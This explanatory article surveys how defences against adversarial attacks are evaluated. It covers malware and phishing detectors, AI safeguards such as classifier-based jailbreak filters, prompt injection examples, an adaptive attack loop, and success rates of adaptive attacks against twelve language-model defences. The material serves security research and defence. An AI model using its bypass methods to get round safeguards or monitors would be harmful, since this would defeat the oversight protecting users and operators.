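# Real-world evaluation of defences against adversarial attacks on security systems

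## Security systems, adversarial attacks and what a test of a defence measures

Real-world evaluation of defences against adversarial attacks measures how well a security system works in live use, while people are trying to get past it. A security system is any system whose job is to detect or block hostile activity, such as a malware scanner, a phishing filter, or the checks an AI company places around a model to keep users from getting help with a chemical weapon. An adversarial attack is an input or action designed to make such a system, or the model inside it, err. Attackers see what gets blocked and try something else, so a measurement taken before they adapt can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how well the system will work next year.

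### Three security systems

A malware scanner sorts harmful files from harmless ones. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of 3.2 million files for training and testing such scanners. All the files first appeared between September 2023 and December 2024 on VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. The scanner that the team trained on this collection converts each file into a list of up to 2,568 numbers, which describe properties such as its size, the kinds of text it contains and details of its digital signature. A set of decision trees then turns the list into a score.

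Phishing filters do the same for messages and web pages that impersonate a bank or an employer. Google says Gmail's protections help block more than 99.9% of threats before they reach an inbox. Calculating that percentage requires a count of the threats that got through, but an operator knows only about those that somebody later noticed. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial filter for web pages. Several image classifiers, including one that detects known logos and another that detects login forms, together produce a "phishing confidence" score for each page. The system automatically blocks or allows the page if the score is clear, and otherwise sends it to a human analyst.

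The third example is an AI safeguard from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is designed to stop conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as it writes its answer, scores every exchange. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go on to a larger classifier, itself a language model. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

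### From a score to a decision

All three systems output a number, and somebody has to set the detection threshold, which is how high that number must be before the system blocks.

Suppose a company receives 10,100 messages in a morning, 100 of them phishing, and a filter scores each message between 0 and 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter catches 99 of the phishing messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the 10,000 honest ones, so the quarantine folder holds 99 phishing messages and 100 honest ones. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) uses the same proportions to illustrate the base-rate fallacy, which is interpreting an error rate without considering how rare attacks are. Raising the threshold keeps more honest mail out of the folder but lets more phishing through. The lower two rows of the table are invented, but real detectors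 show the same pattern.

| Threshold | Phishing caught (of 100) | Phishing missed | Honest mail blocked (of 10,000) | Share of blocked mail that is phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 70 | 30 | 1 | 99% |

If the phishers reword their messages so that only 40 of the 100 still score above 0.9, a company using that threshold misses 60 attacks a morning instead of 10. Its false alarms stay at 10 because the honest senders haven't changed their messages. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might catch 85 of the reworded messages, but it would also block another 90 honest messages every morning. The attackers' progress may therefore appear as missed attacks or as false alarms, depending on how the defender responds, and a study that reports only one of the two can overlook it.

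The ratio of false alarms to detections is worse for malware. Joyce and colleagues trained their scanner on 52 weeks of files and tested it on files from the following 12. It caught 94.48% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Half of the test files were malicious, a far higher share than on an ordinary computer. If 100 files in a million were malicious, the same scanner would catch about 94 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. This helps explain why, as the team notes, many detection tasks need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

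The scanner's overall score also hides its weaker performance on the files that matter most. The team set aside 6,315 malicious files that none of the antivirus products on VirusTotal had detected at first. A standard measure of a detector is the probability that it gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one. This was 0.997 on the ordinary test files and 0.954 on the files the antivirus products had missed, which means the scanner ranked pairs wrongly about fifteen times as often on the missed files.

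Thresholds also make published figures hard to compare. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's safeguard raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations sampled from live traffic, or about 19 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 0.05% for the new version. But they also rebuilt the older design, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, and it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. So most of the drop from 0.38% was possible without the new design, and the choice of threshold probably explains part of it. Arp and colleagues warn that a researcher who picks the threshold by looking at the test data will report a trade-off that nobody can reproduce on live traffic.

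### Kinds of attack, and the threat model

Evasion means altering a hostile input so that a detector passes it as harmless. For example, a phisher might blur a bank's logo until the image classifier no longer recognises it. In poisoning, the attacker interferes earlier, with the training data or the training process, for example by reporting thousands of spam messages as "not spam" in the hope that the provider will train on the reports.

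Language models brought two more terms, which people often confuse. Prompt injection is text planted in material that an AI system reads, meant to make it follow the attacker instead of its user. For example, an email might contain an instruction for the recipient's AI assistant to forward other emails to a stranger. A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the planted kind "indirect" prompt injection, because it also recognises a direct kind that the user types in.

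No defence stops every attacker, so a claim that a defence works needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can do and can spend. An attacker's knowledge can range from only seeing the outputs for inputs they submit ("black-box") to having the full model and its training data ("white-box"). The attacker's spending gets less attention than it should. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, argue from their work on deployed systems with millions of users that perfect security is usually out of reach, and that defenders should aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth. An attack is also less worthwhile if it damages what the attacker wanted. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks that scatter a request in pieces and disguise the reply, the model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions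 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the safeguard this way therefore gets less accurate answers. The gap between the two figures suggests, however, that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

The threat model also limits what a good result can mean. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, claims robustness only against injected text chosen independently of the defended model. The paper does test a stronger attack, a program that rewrites the injection in response to the model's behaviour, but in most configurations the program never had any successes to learn from. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and leaves open whether the defence would withstand adaptive attacks.

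### The model and the system around it

The learned model is one part of a security system, and attackers have to deal with the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam. The platform first checks whether a script is performing the action, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether its activity looks like an ordinary person's. A classifier then examines the content of the post. A spammer whose post disappears typically cannot tell which step caught it. Researchers who fool a laboratory copy of the classifier with a few hundred queries have tested only the classifier. On the live platform, the check for scripts might have stopped them early.

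The system around a model can also be the weak part. With full access to their organisation's products, Evtimov and colleagues often traced vulnerabilities to the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate does not fix that code. A test of the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the security of the whole system, and there is no general rule for correcting the error.

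Where a defence is placed in a system can matter more than how sophisticated it is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine ways of protecting secrets that a language model had been told not to reveal, using an automated attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in the application's own code succeeded. It checked each reply before the user saw it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Recognising a known secret in a reply is easier than recognising dangerous chemistry, so the result does not apply to every safeguard.

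### Two distinctions among tests

Attacks used to test a defence can be static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed before the defence is built, or without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to defeat the particular defence under test. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who reads the defence's response and revises the next attempt can learn where the defence is strong and where it is weak, which is not possible with a fixed list of prompts. The malware in *EMBER2024* is static in this sense. Real criminals wrote it, many of them no doubt hoping to evade antivirus products, but none of them wrote it to evade the scanner that Joyce's team trained on it.

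Tests also differ in their setting. A laboratory test uses stored data or a copy of the system, with attacks the researchers supply. A field evaluation measures a defence in live use, against attackers the researchers do not direct.

Whether a test takes place in the laboratory or the field does not determine whether its attacks are fixed or adaptive. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a laboratory test with both kinds of attack. For one small model, the success rate of the best attack, averaged over the defences, was 21.7% with fixed templates and 41.8% when the attacker could revise the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Both tests count as laboratory work because the researchers chose the attacker's goals, methods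 and budget.

A field evaluation can be a single snapshot. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the commercial phishing filter's logs for July 2022, in which the system had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. They looked through about half of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that seemed designed to evade detection. The phishers were real attackers acting on their own, and some may well have adapted to this filter. Whether they did cannot be determined from one month of logs, because there is no earlier month to compare. The sample also leaves out every phishing page that the filter confidently classified as legitimate.

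One paper may contain both kinds of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals in the field by running their safeguard on a month of live traffic in "shadow" mode, where it scores conversations without acting on them. They measured robustness with recruited testers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts at eight questions set by the researchers. The testers were free to adapt and were offered a bounty, but they attacked set targets under the company's rules, so this was an adaptive laboratory test. The shadow run never blocked attackers, so it could not provoke them into changing their methods.

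The same test shows why an attack success rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is the share of attempts or the share of goals that succeeded. The testers found one attack that seriously broke the defence, getting usable answers to more than five of the eight questions. That is one success in 200,000 attempts. For someone who needs only one way in, the 30 hours it took to find that attack matter more than the rate per attempt.

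### After release

A real-world evaluation should measure how much protection a defence still provides once it is deployed and attackers respond to it, how long that protection lasts, and what it costs. Few published studies follow a live defence for long enough to do this.

How much harm remains after a defence is introduced depends partly on displacement, meaning attackers moving to another method, channel or victim when the defence blocks the first. A filter may keep stopping every phishing email of the old kind while the phishers switch to text messages. How long a defence lasts depends partly on its time to bypass, the time or effort needed for the first successful attack after its release, though one success by a patient expert differs from a method that anyone can copy. Defences also produce false alarms, use computing and analysts' time, and block some honest users' mail or refuse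 their questions.

Drift is any change over time in the data a detector receives, and attacker adaptation is the part of drift that responds to the defence. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Some of that turnover may come from attackers who noticed that the previous day's document failed, and some from attackers who would have sent a new one anyway, but the percentage doesn't show how much comes from each.

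## How rarely defences are tested in live use, and why

Most published tests of defences take place in the laboratory. In four reviews of the research literature, the share of papers with some kind of live test ranged from zero to about a third, depending largely on how loosely the reviewers defined a live test. None of the reviews was designed to count field evaluations in the strict sense, meaning tests against attackers acting on their own.

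### Four counts

*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides the strictest count. The review, since extended, covers 289 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2021 and June 2026, all on using generative adversarial networks to defend computer systems. A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks that train against each other. One produces artificial data, and the other tries to tell it from real data. A defender might use the pair to make extra examples of a rare attack for training a detector, or to learn what normal network traffic looks like so that unusual traffic stands out. The team graded each paper from E1 to E5 by the most realistic setting in which its defence was tested.

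| Grade | What the authors of the paper did | Papers (of 289) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Tested offline on a single dataset | 131 | 45.3% |
| E2 | Stayed offline but added at least two safeguards, such as three or more public datasets, repeated runs, or a comparison with strong rival methods | 15 | 5.2% |
| E3 | Tested on something that training had not covered, such as another dataset, a later period, an unseen malware family or a new attack | 108 | 37.4% |
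| E4 | Took measurements close to deployment, for example on a physical testbed or on small devices with their resource use recorded | 35 | 12.1% |
| E5 | Ran the defence in sustained live or pilot operation | 0 | 0% |

To earn an E5, a defence has to run for a sustained period on continuously arriving data, as part of somebody's working routine. The evidence might be a record of how many alerts the analysts had to handle, updates to the model while it ran, or how the system recovered after a failure. Replaying stored traffic or testing on a company's private data does not count. The grades describe a test's setting, not its quality, and the team notes that a careful E1 study can be more credible than a careless E4 one. The scale also does not require attackers to have responded, so a filter that ran for a year without anyone trying to evade it could still earn an E5.

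Most of the 289 papers hardly deal with evasion. Only 21 are mainly about making a detector harder to fool, and 196 name no specific threat as their main concern. The team also graded 58 papers in which it found no original experiment, so 45.3% is a share of publications, not experiments. Excluding those 58 would change the percentages, but the figure of zero would stay the same.

Apruzzese and colleagues used a looser criterion. They surveyed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading computer security conferences from 2019 to 2021. In 20% of them, or about 18 papers, the researchers experimented on a real system and not only on a benchmark or a copy. That figure covers both attacks and defences, and only 24 of the 88 papers consider defences, so the share among defence papers could be well above or below 20%. The attackers in these experiments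 were typically the researchers themselves. In one case, a team made real self-driving cars stop by showing them a "phantom", a flat image of a person. Such a test can show that a product on the road has a weakness, but not whether anybody outside the university has tried to exploit it. The survey is also more informative about image recognition than about security systems, because 63% of the papers used images and only 5% used malware, phishing or network intrusions.

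Arp and colleagues include "lab-only evaluation" among ten common mistakes in security research. Researchers make this mistake when they test a system only in the laboratory and do not discuss its practical limitations. Two reviewers read each of 30 papers, which had appeared at the same four conferences over ten years, and found the mistake at least partly present in more than half. They did not count papers whose researchers tested only in the laboratory but said so and limited their claims to match, so the share of papers without any live test is probably higher than the share with the mistake.

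The reviewers then wrote to the papers' 135 authors, and 49 replied. Respondents called lab-only evaluation frequent in security research more often than any of the other nine mistakes, at 92%. The replies covered 13 of the 30 papers, and 92% is probably 12 out of 13, since the other percentages in that part of the survey are also thirteenths. The sample is small, but the respondents work in the field they were describing.

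One of their experiments shows how a flaw can go unnoticed in the laboratory. They trained a detector on harmless Android apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malware came from Google Play instead, it caught 84.6%. The address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to tell the app stores apart. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps in both tests were harmless. An operator using this detector on Google Play would have quickly noticed the problem.

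The most recent count covers deep research agents, which are AI systems that search the web over many rounds and write a report with citations. Anyone who can get such an agent to read a page can try to influence its report. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 34 studies of attacks and defences in this area. Nineteen (55.9%) used a simulated or offline collection of pages, 11 (32.4%) used the live web, and the remaining four inserted a controlled page into real search results. Fourteen of the studies tested a defence, four of them on the live web. Here too, "live" means that the tests used the real web, not that they involved real attackers. One of the four measured how often agents invent references, which requires no attacker.

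### What the counts leave out

Mail providers, antivirus companies and AI companies run defences against real attackers every day, and presumably measure the results. Little of that work would appear in these reviews. Luo and colleagues excluded companies' blog posts, and the review of generative adversarial networks admitted only peer-reviewed papers, but a company with a good field result may well announce it only on its own website. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues say that their count of zero shows an absence of published evidence, and that private or classified deployments may exist.

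Their finding of no E5 also depends on which papers they could obtain. They sought the full text of 718 papers but could not get 410, many of which were behind paywalls or available only on request. Even if the 289 papers had been a random sample, finding no E5 among them would have been compatible with a true share of about 1% (roughly 3 divided by 289, at the usual 95% confidence). Because the sample was not random, the uncertainty is larger.

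Each review covers a different part of the field: a family of techniques, four academic conferences up to 2021, 30 papers that the reviewers chose as representative, and a single kind of AI product. Averaging their percentages would therefore be meaningless. The reviews do support the modest claim that a reader who searches academic papers for a defence's record in live use will usually not find one.

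### Obstacles that researchers have described

Outsiders can seldom get the access they need to test a production system. Users cannot read its code or see which components it contains, and the operator may charge for queries or limit their number. Apruzzese and colleagues call some systems "invisible" because the people subject to them may not know whether the system did anything, when, or why. Researchers may therefore learn little even from a successful attack. Researchers who changed a few characters in a text got Google Translate to produce wrong translations, but could not tell from the outside whether the fault lay in the translation model or in the code that prepared the text for it.

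Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build AI systems in industry, partly to measure how common restrictions on outside access are (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). A quarter (25.1%) said that third parties had no access to the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs. About a third (32.8%) said that outsiders could only submit queries and see the results. Excluding the 25.1% who skipped at least one of the questions, these shares rise to about 33% and 44%. When asked how many queries they allowed, 36.5% of participants said none, 15.5% said any number, and only 4.8% said between 100 and 1,000, the range that many evasion attacks in the research literature need.

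Only 13.7% of the participants worked in cybersecurity, so operators of malware scanners may be more or less restrictive than this group. Even with permission to send queries, a researcher would need the operator's logs for a field evaluation, because they show what real attackers sent, what the system did with it, and whether that was the right decision.

Apruzzese and colleagues report one practical obstacle, which is that academics struggle even to contact the people who run these systems. They suggest that companies publish clear rules for outside testing, assign staff to answer researchers' requests, and release at least a rough diagram of how their systems fit together. Some companies are more open, though. One defence went from the laboratory into live use in Gmail, and some AI companies now give selected outside evaluators access.

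A company may run an excellent field test and keep the result secret. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that this distorts the public record, because outsiders publish the weaknesses they find while companies have little reason to describe their protections in the same detail. It cites a review of attacks that copy an AI model out of a phone or other device, in which the reviewers were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several categories of attack. Such defences may well exist, but if specialists who looked for them could not find them, nobody else outside the companies can evaluate them.

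Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of what a filter misses would help people get past it. The security company Kaspersky and the equipment maker Huawei already offer a compromise for ordinary software. They run "transparency centres", secure sites where visitors can inspect source code without taking it away. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, proposed extending the idea to machine learning. Visitors to such a centre could check how a defence works, but they would also need to see the logs to learn how attackers had responded to it.

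Luo and colleagues say that research on AI agents stays in simulation because live tests put real users at risk. Testing a commercial research agent from start to finish against planted falsehoods means publishing them where the agent will find them, and other people's reports may then repeat them. None of the 34 studies did this. One team's attack needed changes to only about 13 words on a page that agents often retrieve, but on commercial products the team only analysed which pages the agents fetched.

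Testing a defence in live use can itself harm users. A new filter may block legitimate messages, and a fair comparison requires leaving some users without it for a while. Researchers may also have to read private mail to check the filter's decisions. Arp and colleagues would ideally like to see every proposed system deployed, but accept that ethics and privacy sometimes rule it out. Running a defence in shadow mode, as Anthropic did, avoids wrongful blocking but gives attackers nothing to respond to.

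Counting a detector's errors requires knowing which inputs were malicious, but in live use those labels may arrive late or not at all. Arp and colleagues describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because with a dependable way of labelling attacks there would be much less need for the detector. Researchers often rely on the verdicts of antivirus products, which disagree with each other and can change over time. Arp and colleagues recommend waiting until the verdicts settle, which improves the labels but means that the results describe older attacks.

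Missed attacks are particularly laborious to count because they are scattered among a much larger number of harmless inputs. Suppose one in every 1,000 messages that a filter delivers is phishing. An analyst who reads 3,000 delivered messages at random will find about three phishing messages, and could easily find one or six. Now suppose the phishers adapt and the rate doubles to two in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual level of significance, the analyst would have to read about 23,500 messages from before it and as many from after. The required number, for each period, is approximately

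7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and 7.84 reflects the chosen levels of certainty. A smaller change costs far more: if the rate rose by half instead of doubling, the analyst would need about 78,000 messages from each period. And a real increase in missed attacks need not mean that the attackers have learned anything about the filter. They may simply be sending more phishing, which is why Arp and colleagues warn that the proportion of malicious inputs can shift as attackers change their behaviour.

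**Cost.** Zhang observes that academics can often demonstrate an attack by themselves, but defending against it may take industrial-scale engineering. For example, a university laboratory with off-the-shelf equipment can work out the contents of a neural network from physical signals given off by the chip running it. Stopping this may take a new chip design. Apruzzese and colleagues add that security evaluations are expensive for companies too, so companies concentrate on the most common threats. Neither work estimates the cost of a field study, so it is unknown how far money alone would fix the shortage of live tests.

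### Obstacles that are plausible but poorly documented

Legal risk is one likely reason defences are rarely tested in live use. A researcher who attacks a live service may break its terms of use or a law against computer misuse, and a company that shares customers' messages with a university may break a privacy law. Published rules for outside testing would reduce the researcher's risk but do little about the company's. None of the reviews or surveys discussed here reports how many studies researchers abandoned, or never proposed, for legal reasons.

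Production systems also change before anyone can repeat a study. Apruzzese and colleagues note that some systems need constant updates, which operators may automate. Luo and colleagues state that tests on the real web are not reproducible, because pages and search rankings keep changing. Other researchers therefore cannot test the same filter against the same attackers months later. This probably discourages researchers whose reputation depends on results that others can confirm, though nobody has shown that it does.

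Luo and colleagues recommend frozen copies of the web, so that different teams can compare attacks and defences under identical conditions. These copies would make laboratory tests much easier to compare, but they would defeat the purpose of a field evaluation, because an attacker inside a frozen copy cannot notice a new defence and change plans. Repeating a study on a live system means running it again on whatever version is then in use. A different result may show how the defence has aged, but it may equally be due to an update, so the study needs a record of every change the operator made.

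The survey by Arp and colleagues comes closest to direct testimony from researchers on how hard live testing is. Respondents thought that several of the ten mistakes, such as choosing unsuitable performance measures, were easy to avoid, but they did not include lab-only evaluation among these. Arp and colleagues did not ask what prevented live testing, so there is no good basis for ranking the obstacles.

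### What researchers gain by publishing attacks

Even a researcher who could overcome all of these obstacles might decide that a field test was not worth two years of work. Zhang argues that academic security research rewards attacks more than defences, and supports this by counting papers, mostly from the reference lists of 16 review articles on areas of AI security. After removing duplicates, Zhang found 644 papers that mainly present an attack and 518 that mainly present a defence, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

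That ratio depends heavily on which summaries were counted. One, on attacks against models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see, cites 172 attack papers and five defences. Another, on methods that mathematically guarantee a model's robustness, cites 162 defences and 19 attacks. Zhang also examined other surveys and reports an average ratio of 2.15 to 1 for the 15 that allowed a comparison. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance, because a survey with five attacks per defence raises the average much more than one with five defences per attack lowers it. Adding up the papers in the same 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.7 to 1.

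In Zhang's main count, papers from security conferences and journals contain 2.1 attacks for every defence, while those from AI conferences and journals contain only 1.12. The ratio is 3.5 to 1 at the USENIX Security Symposium, while defences are in the majority at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 88-paper survey provides an independent check. It covered the four security conferences where Zhang found attacks most clearly ahead, and it includes 64 papers on attacks and 24 on defences, a ratio of about 2.7 to 1.

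Zhang attributes this to a higher standard of proof for defence papers than for attack papers. Researchers can show that an attack works by breaking one version of one model once, but a defence has to hold against every attack that a reviewer can think of, on several models and datasets, without making the system slow or inaccurate. In federated learning, for example, many devices train a shared model by exchanging mathematical updates instead of their data. Some attacks reconstruct the private data from an update, and they often work best when a device has computed the update from a single example. Researchers can publish an attack demonstrated under those conditions, but they have to show that a defence works in more realistic ones. A defence may also weaken another protection, for instance by making a model harder to fool but easier to extract private data from, and reviewers can reasonably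 ask about that too.

A field test would raise the standard further. Researchers who run one give up control over the attackers and may have to report that a defence they invented stopped working after three months. That finding would be awkward for them, although valuable to everyone else. This is an inference from Zhang's argument. Zhang did not count field tests or compare how reviewers treat them. The paper also covers attacks on AI systems of every kind, many of which are not security systems.

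One serious objection Zhang considers is that researchers must learn how systems fail before they can protect them, so a surplus of attacks is normal in a young field. Zhang replies that the surplus appeared around 2016 and grew as the field expanded, when it should have shrunk. A stronger objection is that many defences exist on paper but never reach real systems, because they slow products down, cost money, or require new hardware or new ways of working. If so, more papers about defences would do little for security. Zhang concedes that this may be true in some areas, and widens the proposal to include engineering work, maintaining benchmarks, and better ways for companies to share what they have learned. Zhang still argues that private engineering, however good, leaves no public knowledge of what works.

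Judging by the counts, the second objection seems right. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues found 289 papers on defending systems with a single family of techniques, and none of the defences in them had been through sustained operation. Researchers in that area already have plenty of ideas for defences. A reward for publishing more would probably add to the number of papers without getting any defences into sustained operation, unless it went specifically to people who put a defence into use and reported what happened.

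### What organisations say they worry about

Companies hold the logs and run the live systems, so testing defences in live use depends largely on whether they consider it important. For a 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed staff at 28 organisations. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. One analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing and ordinary malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

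The organisations also worried about different attacks from the ones researchers preferred. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples, the subtly altered inputs that make a model err. Yet 52% of the papers in the survey by Apruzzese and colleagues are about evasion. More basically, security analysts could see almost nothing of what was happening inside machine-learning systems, so Kumar and colleagues recommended that developers start recording important events in a form that analysts could examine later. An organisation without such records cannot carry out a field evaluation.

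The later studies that Apruzzese and colleagues summarise, from 2021 and 2022, suggest little change. When one team asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures against attacks on machine learning, the general reaction was "Why do so?" In 2022 an employee of the security company Sophos said publicly that adversarial examples were not the company's main concern. Its head of AI defended this by asking why Sophos should prioritise them when so many more common attacks already got past detection. This is sensible, because an operator whose filter misses ordinary phishing every day gains more by fixing that than by preparing for an attack from a research paper.

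Companies that gave these replies may still be defending against attackers who adapt. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the word "adversarial" caused a lot of confusion among the practitioners they spoke to, because in security everything is adversarial. A mail provider may spend heavily on stopping phishers who alter their messages, yet tell an interviewer that adversarial machine learning is a low priority, because it takes the term to mean mathematically optimised attacks. Such a company may have the records that a field evaluation needs, but label them as spam rather than as adversarial attacks.

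The surveys are also becoming dated, as most were done before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Grosse and colleagues collected answers in 2023, but did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. A company that now lets an AI agent read its customers' email has a reason to worry about prompt injection that hardly any of the organisations interviewed in 2020 would have had.

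## Laboratory tests with attackers who adapt

Researchers without access to a live system can test a defence against a person or program that learns from failed attempts. Defences that blocked nearly all of a fixed list of attacks have mostly failed such tests, often within a few hundred attempts.

### The procedure

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email and can use the company's chat system. Researchers want to know whether text planted in an email can make the assistant invite a stranger into a private channel. An adaptive test might run like this:

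1. The researchers fix the defence. They choose the model, its instructions, any filters and their thresholds, and leave them alone until the test is over.
2. They state what the attacker knows. An attacker without full access to the model may still see how probable it considered each word of a reply.
3. The attacker proposes one or more attacks. A program might write eight versions of the planted email.
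4. The researchers score each version by running the assistant on it. A plain yes or no gives little guidance, because the early attempts may all fail and the attacker cannot tell which came closest. A second language model may therefore grade each attempt from 1 to 10.
5. The attacker selects the most promising versions, usually keeping some variety.
6. The attacker revises them, using the scores and the assistant's replies, and goes back to step 3.
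7. The test stops when an attack succeeds or the attacker has used up the budget, which may be a number of attempts, a number of hours or a sum of money.

The eight versions and the ten-point scale come from an attack program in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The paper describes most adaptive attacks as some form of the loop in steps 3 to 6.

A success rate from such a test means little without the budget. If every attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

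1 − (1 − p)^k

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) quote Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, under adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The measured rate rose more slowly, presumably because some targets were much harder than others and the attacker soon ran out of easy ones. Even so, the single-attempt rate badly understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

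Scoring is easy to get wrong. In one test in *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacking program had to make a model print a set phrase. The program raised its score by repeating a string many times, but the increase reflected a tendency of language models rather than a weakness in the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Why a static test set overstates protection

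A static test set usually contains attacks that worked on some earlier model. The developers of a newer model or filter may have trained it on those or similar attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* reports tests of GPT-5 Mini in AgentDojo, a simulated office where an AI agent uses email, chat and travel tools, and where some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. With no added defence, the model withstood AgentDojo's standard attack every time, but a search program that could revise its attack succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer could therefore have added a worthless filter to the model, tested it only against the standard attack, and truthfully reported an attack success rate of zero.

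Static tests can also overstate how much protection a model gains from training against known attacks. In the static test, the standard attack succeeded in 35% of cases against Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, and in 5% against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. The search program succeeded in 100% of cases against Llama 3.3 and 96% against MetaSecAlign. The training did slow the program down, since it typically needed 37 attempts to break MetaSecAlign and 14 to break Llama 3.3.

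Old attacks also transfer poorly between models. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, recorded 62 sequences of prompts that had each beaten one of three models, and replayed every sequence three times against each model. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had beaten, but in only 12% against the other two. Testing a new model with attacks collected from an old one is therefore likely to make the new model seem hard to fool, even if it isn't.

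### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers had already learned this with image classifiers. An attacker changes a picture's pixels slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Attack programs normally calculate a gradient, which lists how much the classifier's output would change if each pixel changed a little, and use it to choose the changes that push the classifier towards an error.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading AI conference. Seven of them made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness, but left in place the errors it would have led attackers to. Standard attacks failed because they relied on the gradient. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each of these seven defences, they defeated six completely and one partly.

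In response, later developers began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but these attacks were not always strong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 defences whose developers had tried to test them this way. Developers may also be less determined than outsiders to break a defence they have spent a year on.

One kind of defence did give real protection. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that classifiers became harder to fool when their developers generated new attacks throughout training instead of reusing a stored set, but this protected them only against the kind of attack used in training.

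Language models are harder to test in this way. Small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, so gradients are a less reliable guide. One well-known gradient attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Because automated attacks were so slow and computationally demanding, many developers of defences for language models went back to testing with fixed lists.

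### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Milad Nasr and 13 colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, including Carlini and Tramèr, published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 well-known defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using the attacks they thought most likely to work against each.

| Approach | Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
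|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting: extra instructions or markings tell the model what to trust or how to behave | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% |
| | RPO | – | 98% |
| Training: the model learns from examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | – | 100% |
| | StruQ | – | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Filtering: a separate model flags suspicious text | Protect AI | 15% | 90% |
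| | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% |
| | Model Armor | 28% | 90% |
| | PIGuard | 0% | 71% |
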